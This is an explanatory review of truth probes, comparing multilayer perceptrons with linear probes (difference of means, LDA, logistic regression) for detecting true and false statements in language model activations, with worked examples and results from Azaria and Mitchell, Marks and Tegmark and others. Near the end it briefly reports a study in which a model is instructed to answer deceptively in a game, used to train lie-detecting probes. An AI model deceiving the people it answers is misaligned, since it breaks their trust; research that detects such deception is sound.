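# Multilayer perceptrons versus linear probes for detecting true and false statements in language model activations

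## What a truth probe reads and what a hidden layer adds

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers at every word it processes, and for several years researchers have studied whether these numbers can be used to tell if a sentence is true. A signal inside the model could warn readers of false statements that are hard to spot in the text, because language models write them as fluently as correct ones. Researchers usually look for this signal with a probe, a small classifier that learns from the model's internal numbers while the model itself stays fixed.

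The two main kinds of truth probe are linear probes and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). A linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. An MLP is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer between its input and output. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, found that an MLP could sort true statements from false ones on topics absent from its training data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly, in which case a linear probe should do about as well. A linear probe also gives researchers a single direction that they can write down, compare between datasets, or push the model's activations along. An MLP offers no such direction, and it has far more parameters with which to fit accidents of its training data.

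### From a sentence to a score

A tokenizer splits the statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia." into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, perhaps The, city, of, R, iga, is, in, Latvia and the full stop. The model gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector at each token using information from that token and the ones before it. The vector at one token after one layer is an activation, written h here. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) lists 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many of these studies. In this model, the nine tokens of the Riga sentence have 297 activations, counting the vectors that enter the first layer, and a probe normally uses one of them.

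Most researchers take the activation from the last token, because information in these models flows only from left to right. The activation at "city", for example, cannot depend on the later words "Riga" and "Latvia". Marks and Tegmark also had experimental grounds for the choice. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, replaced single activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far each replacement shifted the model's output from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Replacements had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. For their probes, they used the activation at the statement's full stop, at layer 15. When they used the statement's last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected only that word, so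 statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

A probe can also read the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) preferred these outputs in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They had 1,024 heads to choose from in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

Given the activation h, a linear probe computes a score:

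s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b shifts that sum. If h had only three numbers, (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and the probe had weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.25) and b = −0.2, the score s would be 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The probe labels a statement "true" when the score is positive. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, in this case about 0.57.

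The points where s = 0 form a flat boundary through the space of activations, and w is perpendicular to it. Moving an activation along w raises the score, so w is the truth direction. Training fits w and b to a set of labelled statements, using a method such as logistic regression, difference of means or linear discriminant analysis (LDA). The label on "Riga is in Latvia" records that the statement is true, not that the model "believes" it. This is one reason Marks and Tegmark used only simple statements that their models very likely understood.

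### What the hidden layer can do

An MLP with one hidden layer computes its score in two steps:

s = v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b

Each row of the matrix W acts like a small linear probe that takes a weighted sum of h, and c adds an offset to each sum. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Finally, v weights these values and b shifts their sum. Without the ReLU, the formula would multiply out to (Wᵀv)·h + (v·c + b), which is just a linear probe with more parameters. The ReLU makes each hidden unit contribute only on one side of its own flat boundary, so the overall boundary can bend where it crosses one of these flat boundaries.

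A hidden layer makes the probe much larger. For a 4,096-dimensional activation, a linear probe has 4,096 weights and one offset, or 4,097 parameters. An MLP with 256 hidden units has 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 weights in W, 256 numbers each in c and v, and one in b. The total is 1,049,089 parameters, about 256 times as many as the linear probe has.

What this buys is easiest to see with four points. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, each 1 if some feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose a statement is true when exactly one of the two features is present. Then (1,0) and (0,1) are true while (0,0) and (1,1) are false. Logicians call this label XOR, for "exclusive or". A linear probe that got all four right would need:

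- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, for the true points
- b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, for the false ones

Add the two conditions for the true points and w₁ + w₂ + 2b must be positive. Add the two for the false points and the same quantity must be negative. So no such probe exists. (On paper, the true points sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line cuts off both without taking in one of the others.) An MLP needs just two hidden units:

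s = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − 2·ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) − 0.5

This gives 0.5 at both true points and −0.5 at both false ones. Negation can pose the same kind of problem, since the truth of "Riga is not in Latvia" depends on the combination of the word "not" and whether Riga is in Latvia.

Real activations, however, have thousands of coordinates. If the language model has already computed whether both features are present and stored the answer in a third coordinate h₃, then the weighted sum h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 0.5 classifies the same four points correctly. An MLP probe has an advantage only where the layer it uses does not already contain such an answer.

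An MLP needs only two ReLU hidden units to copy any linear probe, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The best MLP therefore fits the training data at least as well as the best linear probe, but it may do worse on new statements.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe puts on the right side of a threshold, usually 0.5 on the squeezed scale. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn true statement gets a higher score than a randomly drawn false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The two measures can disagree badly. Here are made-up scores from two probes on six statements:

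| Statement | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| True | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| True | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| False | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| False | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| False | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Both probes rank the six statements in the same order. Each scores the true statement higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, for an AUROC of 0.89. But at a threshold of 0.5, probe A classifies five of the six statements correctly, while probe B classifies all six as true and gets only three right. With a threshold of 0.9, probe B also gets five right.

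Real probes can need a different threshold on new text. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 statements that the language model OPT-6.7b had written, and the best layer had an accuracy of 0.636 and an AUROC of 0.761. The classifier was calling too many statements true. When they used 30% of the statements to set a new threshold, which averaged about 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 0.713. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found a similar problem with medical questions. For one of their four models, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the text.

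The choice of measure can also create a difference between a linear probe and an MLP. On a synthetic set of simple facts, Aiersilan's two probes of Llama-3.1-8B both reached an AUROC of 1.00, each at its own best layer. At the 0.5 threshold, the linear probe's accuracy was 0.933 and the MLP's was 0.988. Both probes ranked the statements essentially perfectly, so the 5.5-point gap in accuracy comes from a poorly placed threshold for the linear probe.

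The XOR points show the opposite error. A linear probe with score h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 classifies three of the four correctly, but its AUROC is exactly 0.5, which is chance level. No other weights would raise the AUROC, because a positive w₁ ranks (1,0) correctly above (0,0) but wrongly ranks (1,1) above (0,1), and a negative w₁ does the reverse. The same holds for w₂.

### The statements

Much of the evidence comes from statements that researchers generate from templates. Marks and Tegmark filled in "The city of [city] is in [country]" from a list of large cities, once with the right country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each appeared among the right answers, so that a probe could not gain accuracy by associating countries such as China with true statements. They also used templates for Spanish vocabulary ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'"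 is false) and for 1,980 number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

Azaria and Mitchell's True-False set is larger and more varied, with 6,084 sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For five of the topics, they took a true sentence from a table and made a false version by swapping in a value from another row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

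Negated statements, which add "not" to such sentences, help separate truth from plausibility. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a statement about a city and the log probability the model gave it, but a correlation of −0.63 for the negated versions. A probe that has learned to detect likely text rather than truth will therefore do well on the original statements and fail on the negated ones.

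Question-answer pairs are messier. TruthfulQA, the best known source, contains questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and Aiersilan pairs each question with its correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, build similar pairs from TruthfulQA and two other multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and OpenBookQA. For most datasets that have no wrong answers, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write convincing ones.

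In all these cases the model only reads what someone else supplied. A deployed detector would have to classify the model's own answers, which are harder to label. Three people labeled Azaria and Mitchell's 245 statements from OPT-6.7b by searching the web and taking a majority vote. They almost always agreed, but they marked as false a sentence saying that Lima gets one hour of sunshine a day, which Azaria and Mitchell note is true in winter. Results on supplied statements also may not carry over to these answers. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found that a classifier trained on the True-False set transferred poorly to facts that language models had generated from TruthfulQA and the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

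Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, work at a much larger scale. They sample 32 answers to each trivia question and use fuzzy text matching to label which are correct. They then append the word "True" or "False" to each answer and train the probe to predict whether the appended word fits. That label is an XOR of correctness and the appended word, so the task has the form that favours an MLP.

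### The nonlinear gain

The quantity to compare across these studies is the nonlinear gain:

nonlinear gain = AUROC of the MLP probe − AUROC of the best linear probe

An MLP must be compared with the best linear probe on the same activations and test statements, because the measured gain depends heavily on which linear probe is the baseline. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran several linear probes on activations from three models and three datasets. The difference of means averaged an AUROC of 0.834, LDA with a correction for noisy estimates 0.920, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights 0.952. Suppose an MLP also scored 0.952 on those activations. Its gain would be 0.118 over the difference of means, 0.032 over LDA, and zero over logistic regression. Someone who had tried only the difference of means would conclude that truth has a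 strongly nonlinear form in these models.

Even a good linear method can be a weak baseline if it is fitted on too little data. Bhandari and colleagues first fitted LDA for Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 examples and got an AUROC of 0.557, against 0.687 for the MLP. Fitting it on all 1.22 million training examples raised its AUROC to 0.610, which closed 41% of the gap. The same change closed 25% of the gap for Qwen2.5-3B. The MLP kept a sizeable advantage on both models, but a good part of the original gap came from fitting LDA on too few examples.

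Both probes have to be tested on the same statements because the gains at issue are often smaller than the noise. Mishra and colleagues tested on 200 statements, and for Llama-3-8B their linear probe's AUROC of 0.802 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.86. Two probes tested on different samples of that size could easily differ by 0.05 by chance. Using the same sample for both removes much of this chance difference. The choice of layer also affects the comparison. Mishra and colleagues ran their MLP at the layer where the linear probe had scored best, which slightly favors the linear probe. Bhandari and colleagues chose the layer for each probe individually, using separate validation questions.

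A hidden layer can make a probe worse. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), two linear methods, logistic regression and the support vector machine, had the highest accuracies on true and false statements, ahead of the MLP. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared the probes on Hindi, English and a mixture of the two. In several conditions with few examples of the rarer class, the MLP fell far below the linear probe, most likely because it had overfitted. An MLP with a million parameters can easily overfit a small training set, and Aiersilan's MLPs learned from about 280 examples each.

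## Three ways to fit a linear truth direction

Most linear truth probes are fit by difference of means, LDA or logistic regression. All three score an activation h as w·h + b and differ only in how they set w and b. The choice of method determines how strong a baseline an MLP has to beat.

### How each method chooses its weights

Let μ₁ be the average activation of the true statements in a training set, and μ₀ the average of the false ones. The simplest rule labels a new statement "true" if its activation h lies closer to μ₁ than to μ₀, or in other words if ‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² is positive. Multiplying this out cancels the two ‖h‖² terms and leaves

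2(μ₁ − μ₀)·h − (‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²)

The difference-of-means probe is a linear probe whose weights point along w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for true and false statements. Its boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages, perpendicular to the line joining them. The method only has to estimate these averages, so it works even with few statements. It is the best possible rule if the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution around their average, with equal spread in every direction.

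Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and LDA corrects for this. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The squared distance from h to an average μ becomes (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), so a step counts for less in a direction where statements differ a lot anyway. The same cancellation then gives

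w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, no classifier, including an MLP, can rank statements better than this linear probe. If their covariances differ, the squared terms no longer cancel and the best boundary is curved.

The correction requires an estimate of Σ, which has 8,390,656 distinct entries when activations have 4,096 coordinates. If there are fewer statements than coordinates, the estimate has no inverse, so researchers usually shrink it toward a simpler matrix before inverting it.

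Logistic regression uses neither averages nor covariances. It looks for the w and b that make the training labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. Write tᵢ = 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false, and pᵢ for the probability of "true" that the probe gives it. The method minimises

−(sum over i of [tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

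w = (1/λ) × (sum over i of (tᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ)

Training a logistic regression probe moves w toward the activation of each true statement and away from the activation of each false one, in proportion to the probe's error on that statement. Statements that the probe already classifies correctly with high confidence have little effect on w. Logistic regression assumes only that the log odds of a statement being true are a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so the classes need not be Gaussian.

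The result depends heavily on λ, the size of the penalty. When there are more coordinates than statements, a flat boundary can almost always separate the true and false training statements perfectly, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. With a very large λ, w shrinks toward zero and every pᵢ approaches the overall share of true statements. The formula then reduces to a small multiple of μ₁ − μ₀, the difference of means again. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses λ = 10, after rescaling every coordinate to mean zero and variance one. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression without a penalty finds the LDA direction when given unlimited data from two Gaussian classes that share a covariance.

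### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the second one, h₂, records how famous the city in a statement is. It averages zero for true and false statements alike and has a standard deviation of 4, so by itself it carries no information about truth. The first coordinate does carry some, but half of h₂ leaks into it:

h₁ = (+1 if true, −1 if false) + ½h₂ + noise

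The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), and this probe ignores h₂ completely. For LDA, the variance of h₁ within a class is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, the variance of h₂ is 16, and their covariance is 8. Writing the rows of each matrix one after the other:

Σ = [4.25, 8; 8, 16]

Σ⁻¹ = [4, −2; −2, 1.0625]

w = Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = (8, −4)

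The LDA score is 8h₁ − 4h₂, or eight times h₁ − ½h₂, which removes the leak exactly. Here are four statements, leaving out the noise:

| Statement | h₁ | h₂ | Difference of means (2h₁) | LDA (8h₁ − 4h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous city | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| True, obscure city | −1 | −4 | −2 | 8 |
| False, famous city | 1 | 4 | 2 | −8 |
| False, obscure city | −3 | −4 | −6 | −8 |

The difference of means ranks the false statement about a famous city above the true statement about an obscure one. If h₂ and the noise are Gaussian, its AUROC over all statements is 0.754, while LDA reaches 0.998. Logistic regression with a light penalty and enough data would match LDA. A well-trained MLP would also match LDA but could not beat it, because the best boundary is a straight line. Someone who compared the MLP only with the difference of means would see an AUROC gain of 0.244 and wrongly attribute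 it to nonlinear structure in the data.

Collecting the statements in pairs does not solve this. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* points out that subtracting the means of paired examples cancels whatever the members of a pair share, such as the city. This gives a cleaner estimate of the direction, but the direction in the example was already exactly right, and fame still distorted each individual statement's score.

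The LDA weight of −4 on h₂ only cancels noise, but it is easy to misread as a sign that h₂ has something to do with truth. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about the same mistake in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In one of their examples, LDA gave a channel with no information about the class twice the weight of the informative channel, and this raised the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92. To interpret the weights, they recommend multiplying them by the covariance matrix. In the city example, this gives Σ(8, −4) = (2, 0), which is the difference of means. LDA is therefore better for classifying statements, while the difference of means better describes how activations change between false and true ones.

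LDA's correction can also make the probe worse on a new dataset. Suppose the new dataset has the same spread in h₂, but h₂ no longer contributes to h₁. The difference of means now outperforms LDA, scoring 0.998 against 0.754, because LDA still subtracts ½h₂. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark apply the covariance correction only when they test a probe on the dataset it was trained on.

The two directions in the example are only about 27 degrees apart, but they can differ far more in a real model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studied how models rank competing instructions, not how they represent truth, fitted all three methods to activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Each method separated the classes cleanly, but the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.022 between the difference of means and LDA, and 0.296 between LDA and logistic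 regression. Many different directions can separate the same labels, so high accuracy does not show that a probe has found the direction the model uses.

### Marks and Tegmark's case for a linear representation

Marks and Tegmark did much to popularize the difference of means as a truth probe, under the name mass-mean probing. The first version of their paper, from October 2023, covers LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, and a later version covers LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

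In addition to using simple templates for cities, Spanish words and numbers, they joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For the "and" sentences, they made each statement true independently with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that half of the combined sentences were true. They also took messier datasets from other researchers, including 1,200 claims about companies and 31,960 statements that test factual recall. They made another dataset, called "likely", from 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one. A probe trained on this dataset learns to detect plausible text without any truth labels.

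Marks and Tegmark's first piece of evidence is a set of plots made with principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements from the simple templates formed visibly separate groups along the top two directions. In the first version of the paper, they also removed the top components and found that almost no linear information about truth remained. Using templates helps truth show up in the top components, since statements from one template differ in little else. On some of the messier datasets, the top components instead captured things like sentence structure.

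The plots also showed that the direction separating true from false statements can differ between datasets. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, and at one layer the directions for city statements and their negations were roughly at right angles. Marks and Tegmark favor the explanation that the model represents truth alongside other features that agree with truth in some datasets and not in others. One such feature may be how closely two things are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in the true sentence "Beijing is in China", but also in the false sentence "Beijing is not in China". Training probes on statements together with their opposites should cancel such a feature, and it did improve the probes' accuracy on other datasets.

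Their second piece of evidence is that probes transfer between datasets. They trained probes on 80% of one dataset and tested them on the others, using the difference of means, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no truth labels and looks for consistent answers to a statement and its negation. After training only on number comparisons, all three kinds of probe classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the 13B and 70B models. The difference of means did about as well as the other two on average, except in the smallest model, where it did worse. The transfer suggests that the probes learned something close to truth, since nothing else in a statement like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" seems likely to help with Spanish vocabulary.

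Marks and Tegmark's results show that a flat boundary is enough for very simple statements in fairly large models. They did not train an MLP, so their results do not measure how much a curved boundary would improve accuracy. If a flat boundary is already 95% accurate, a curved one could add at most five percentage points.

### Pushing activations along the direction

The third piece of evidence comes from changing the activations. Marks and Tegmark showed the model a few Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new one without a label. They added the truth direction to the model's activations around the end of the new statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one.

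They then measured how much of the gap between false and true statements this shift closed. If the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" were normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raised the value for false statements to 0.3, the effect would be 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing. An effect of 1 means it moved false statements all the way to the normal value for true ones, or the reverse.

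| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
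| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means had far larger effects than logistic regression, although the two probes were about equally accurate on these translations. The city example suggests why. Adding (2, 0) to the average false statement at (−1, 0) moves it exactly onto the average true one. The LDA direction, scaled to produce the same change in LDA score, moves it to (0.6, −0.8), where a true statement about a slightly more obscure city would lie, so it changes the city's fame as well as the statement's truth. With thousands of coordinates, side effects like this could add up. In the first version of Marks and Tegmark's paper, the best intervention changed LLaMA-13B's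 average prediction from "TRUE" with probability 77% to "FALSE" with probability 92%.

### One hyperplane for many datasets

Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred between sets of short, simple sentences. Liu and colleagues tested whether a single hyperplane, or flat boundary, could separate true from false statements across much more varied text. They trained a logistic regression probe for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA alone. Its accuracy was 82.3% on new TruthfulQA questions but 54.4% on eight other datasets, barely above chance. The accuracy of a difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% accuracy on the other datasets.

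They then gathered 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They tested on the same eight as before, which involve short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. The training data always included the other 41 datasets, and in some runs also training examples from the eight. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Fine-tuning the whole model |
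|---|---|---|---|
| Other kinds of task only | 70.5% | 69.2% | 77.7% |
| Also other datasets of the same kind | 69.5% | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| Also examples from the test dataset | 71.6% | 79.1% | 85.2% |

Variety in the training data mattered much more than quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The table also shows the trade-off from the city example. Logistic regression gains almost ten points when its training data include the test dataset, because it can adapt to the correlations in that dataset. The difference of means gains about one point, but it does slightly better than logistic regression on unfamiliar tasks.

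Liu and colleagues see these results as a hopeful sign that a universal truthfulness hyperplane exists, but the evidence is fairly weak. An average accuracy of 70% leaves many errors when chance is 50%. The accuracy of the difference-of-means method also varied, from 58.5% on one set of short-answer questions to 82.6% on another. A shared direction that carries only part of the signal would explain these results equally well.

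They did not train an MLP either. Their only nonlinear comparison was to fine-tune the whole language model to judge answers. This beat logistic regression by 8.4 points on unfamiliar tasks, but fine-tuning changes the activations themselves, so the gain does not show that a nonlinear probe would do better. When they applied the original model's logistic regression probe unchanged to the fine-tuned model's activations, its accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2%, which is about 70% of the gain from fine-tuning. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from activations that separate true from false more cleanly.

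### Truth, or something that goes with it

A probe can be accurate on every available dataset without detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this is likely, because researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and such statements tend to share other properties. A probe might instead detect whether a sentence is commonly believed, easy to verify online, or both true and free of negation. If some labels are wrong, a probe for "commonly believed" could even score higher than a perfect truth probe. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes using Azaria and Mitchell's MLP approach on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated scientific facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding a hidden layer therefore does not prevent this problem.

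They also argue that a representation of truth has to be something the model uses. They compare a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The forecaster can predict well by reversing the uncle's advice, but those predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle does not trade on them. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate labels from activations that the model does not use as a representation of truth.

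Marks and Tegmark's interventions address this second point, because a direction that changes the model's answers is connected to something the model uses. Marks and Tegmark also partly address the first point by showing that probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Their truth probes must therefore be detecting more than plausibility. They concede that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

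The interventions are weaker evidence than they first appear, because a direction that classifies truth poorly had nearly as large an effect as one fitted to true and false statements. In the 13B model, the difference of means from likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the one from city statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish translations, the only statements they used to test interventions. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would have been more informative.

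There is also a mathematical reason to expect adding μ₁ − μ₀ to work. In a blog post, the AI research group EleutherAI proved that any linear predictor that beats a constant guess on a set of labels must have a positive inner product with the difference of means for those labels. Adding μ₁ − μ₀ therefore raises the score of every such predictor, which makes it the safest direction to push when nobody knows which predictor the model relies on. But the guarantee also covers a model that relies on some correlate of truth, so a successful push does not show that the model relies on truth itself. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raise a related doubt about whether a successful edit shows where truthfulness resides. They used linear probes to pick 16 attention heads and found an edit to those heads that made a model about as truthful as fine-tuning the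 whole model did, but they concluded that those heads are not responsible for truthfulness.

Comparing directions does not settle the question either, because different methods can give nearly perpendicular directions even when fitted to the same labels. The three methods in *How Language Models Choose Sides* did so in some cases. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they did not, and found its direction nearly perpendicular to a truth probe's. This suggests, but does not establish, that being believed and being true are separate features in the model.

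Better evidence comes from data where truth and its correlates differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses a game in which a model answers truthfully under some instructions and deceptively under others. In the truthful rounds, the model's output always matches the correct answer, so a probe trained only on those rounds could be tracking either. Such probes followed the correct answer in the middle layers, but their scores inverted in later ones. The paper recommends also training truth probes on deceptive examples whenever labelled ones exist.

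## The MLP truth classifier and its replications

The best known MLP truth probe is Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA ("Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations"), which came out six months before Marks and Tegmark's paper. They reasoned that a language model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because truth affects what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text will probably call this a past misconception. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it may move on to the other planets.

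They also explained how a model could write a false sentence despite having such a record. A model generates one token at a time and cannot change earlier ones. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural way to begin, since Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but it leaves few true endings. When they gave GPT-4 this beginning in March 2023, it added "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

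### How SAPLMA works

The True-False set has 1,458 sentences about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 scientific facts. About half of the sentences in each topic are true. For each sentence, the classifier gets one activation of 4,096 numbers. Azaria and Mitchell's paper does not specify which token the activation comes from. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and found from the code that it was the last token.

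Azaria and Mitchell used two models with 32 layers each, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, and trained separate classifiers on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. They left out the early layers, which probably handle low-level features of the text. They suspected that the last layer might not be the best, since it is mainly used to predict the next token.

The classifier has three hidden layers, with 256, 128 and 64 ReLU units, followed by a logistic output. It has 1,090,049 parameters, or at least 199 per training sentence. Azaria and Mitchell trained it for five epochs (passes through the training data) with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. They did not tune any of these settings.

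They trained the classifier on five of the six topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. To do well on the left-out topic, the classifier has to use something that true sentences on different topics share, since having learned which cities are in which countries doesn't help it classify sentences about animals. They ran each test three times with different starting weights and averaged the results.

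### Accuracy by layer and topic

Averaged over the six topics, the accuracies were:

| Layer | OPT-6.7b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| 32 (last) | 64.5% | 71.1% |

The paper's headline range of 71% to 83% comes from the best layer of each model. For Llama-2-7b, that was the earliest layer they tried, so a still earlier one might have done better. Accuracy also varied a lot between topics, even at the best layers:

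| Topic left out of training | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama-2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.3% | 92.2% |
| Inventions | 72.7% | 89.4% |
| Companies | 81.2% | 86.6% |
| Scientific facts | 68.2% | 82.5% |
| Animals | 60.6% | 77.7% |
| Chemical elements | 62.0% | 69.4% |

Azaria and Mitchell guess that the models had read more about cities and companies than about animals and elements.

Azaria and Mitchell compared SAPLMA with several baselines. A network of the same design reached only 54.3% accuracy when trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. Showing OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asking it to label the next sentence gave about 54%. Comparing the probabilities of a sentence after "It is true that" and "It is false that" gave 55.9%. The BERT result shows that an MLP of this size cannot classify statements well from just any representation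 of the sentence.

But the paper does not include a linear probe on the same activations. The study shows that an MLP can decode truth from these activations on unfamiliar topics, but not that the hidden layers are necessary, because a linear probe might also have reached 83%. Haller and colleagues later trained a linear counterpart to the MLP.

Azaria and Mitchell checked for overfitting. At layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, the classifier labelled 86.4% of its training sentences correctly. When they shuffled the labels at random, this fell to 62.5%. They concluded that the network cannot fully memorize the training data and must therefore rely on real patterns.

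The part about capacity is almost certainly wrong. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can fit nearly any labelling of 5,000 points, unless the points are arranged in some special way. An MLP can copy any linear probe, so SAPLMA's network should be able to fit shuffled labels too, given enough training. It probably failed because five epochs were too few. The comparison still shows that the real labels are much easier to learn than random ones. Stopping early may also have helped the classifier on new topics by limiting how much it could memorize. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tunes the length of training, trying limits of 5 and 50 epochs with the same network.

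When Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA on the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, the best layer changed to layer 28, whose AUROC was about 0.04 higher than layer 20's. They had no good explanation for the change. GPT-4, which was given only the text, labelled 84.4% of these sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for SAPLMA with an adjusted threshold.

### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell tried SAPLMA on a few extra sentences, including two with a negation. It gave "Humans don't need water" a score of 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" a score of 0.08. Both sentences are false, so the low scores are correct, but a classifier that labeled every negated sentence false would also have got them right.

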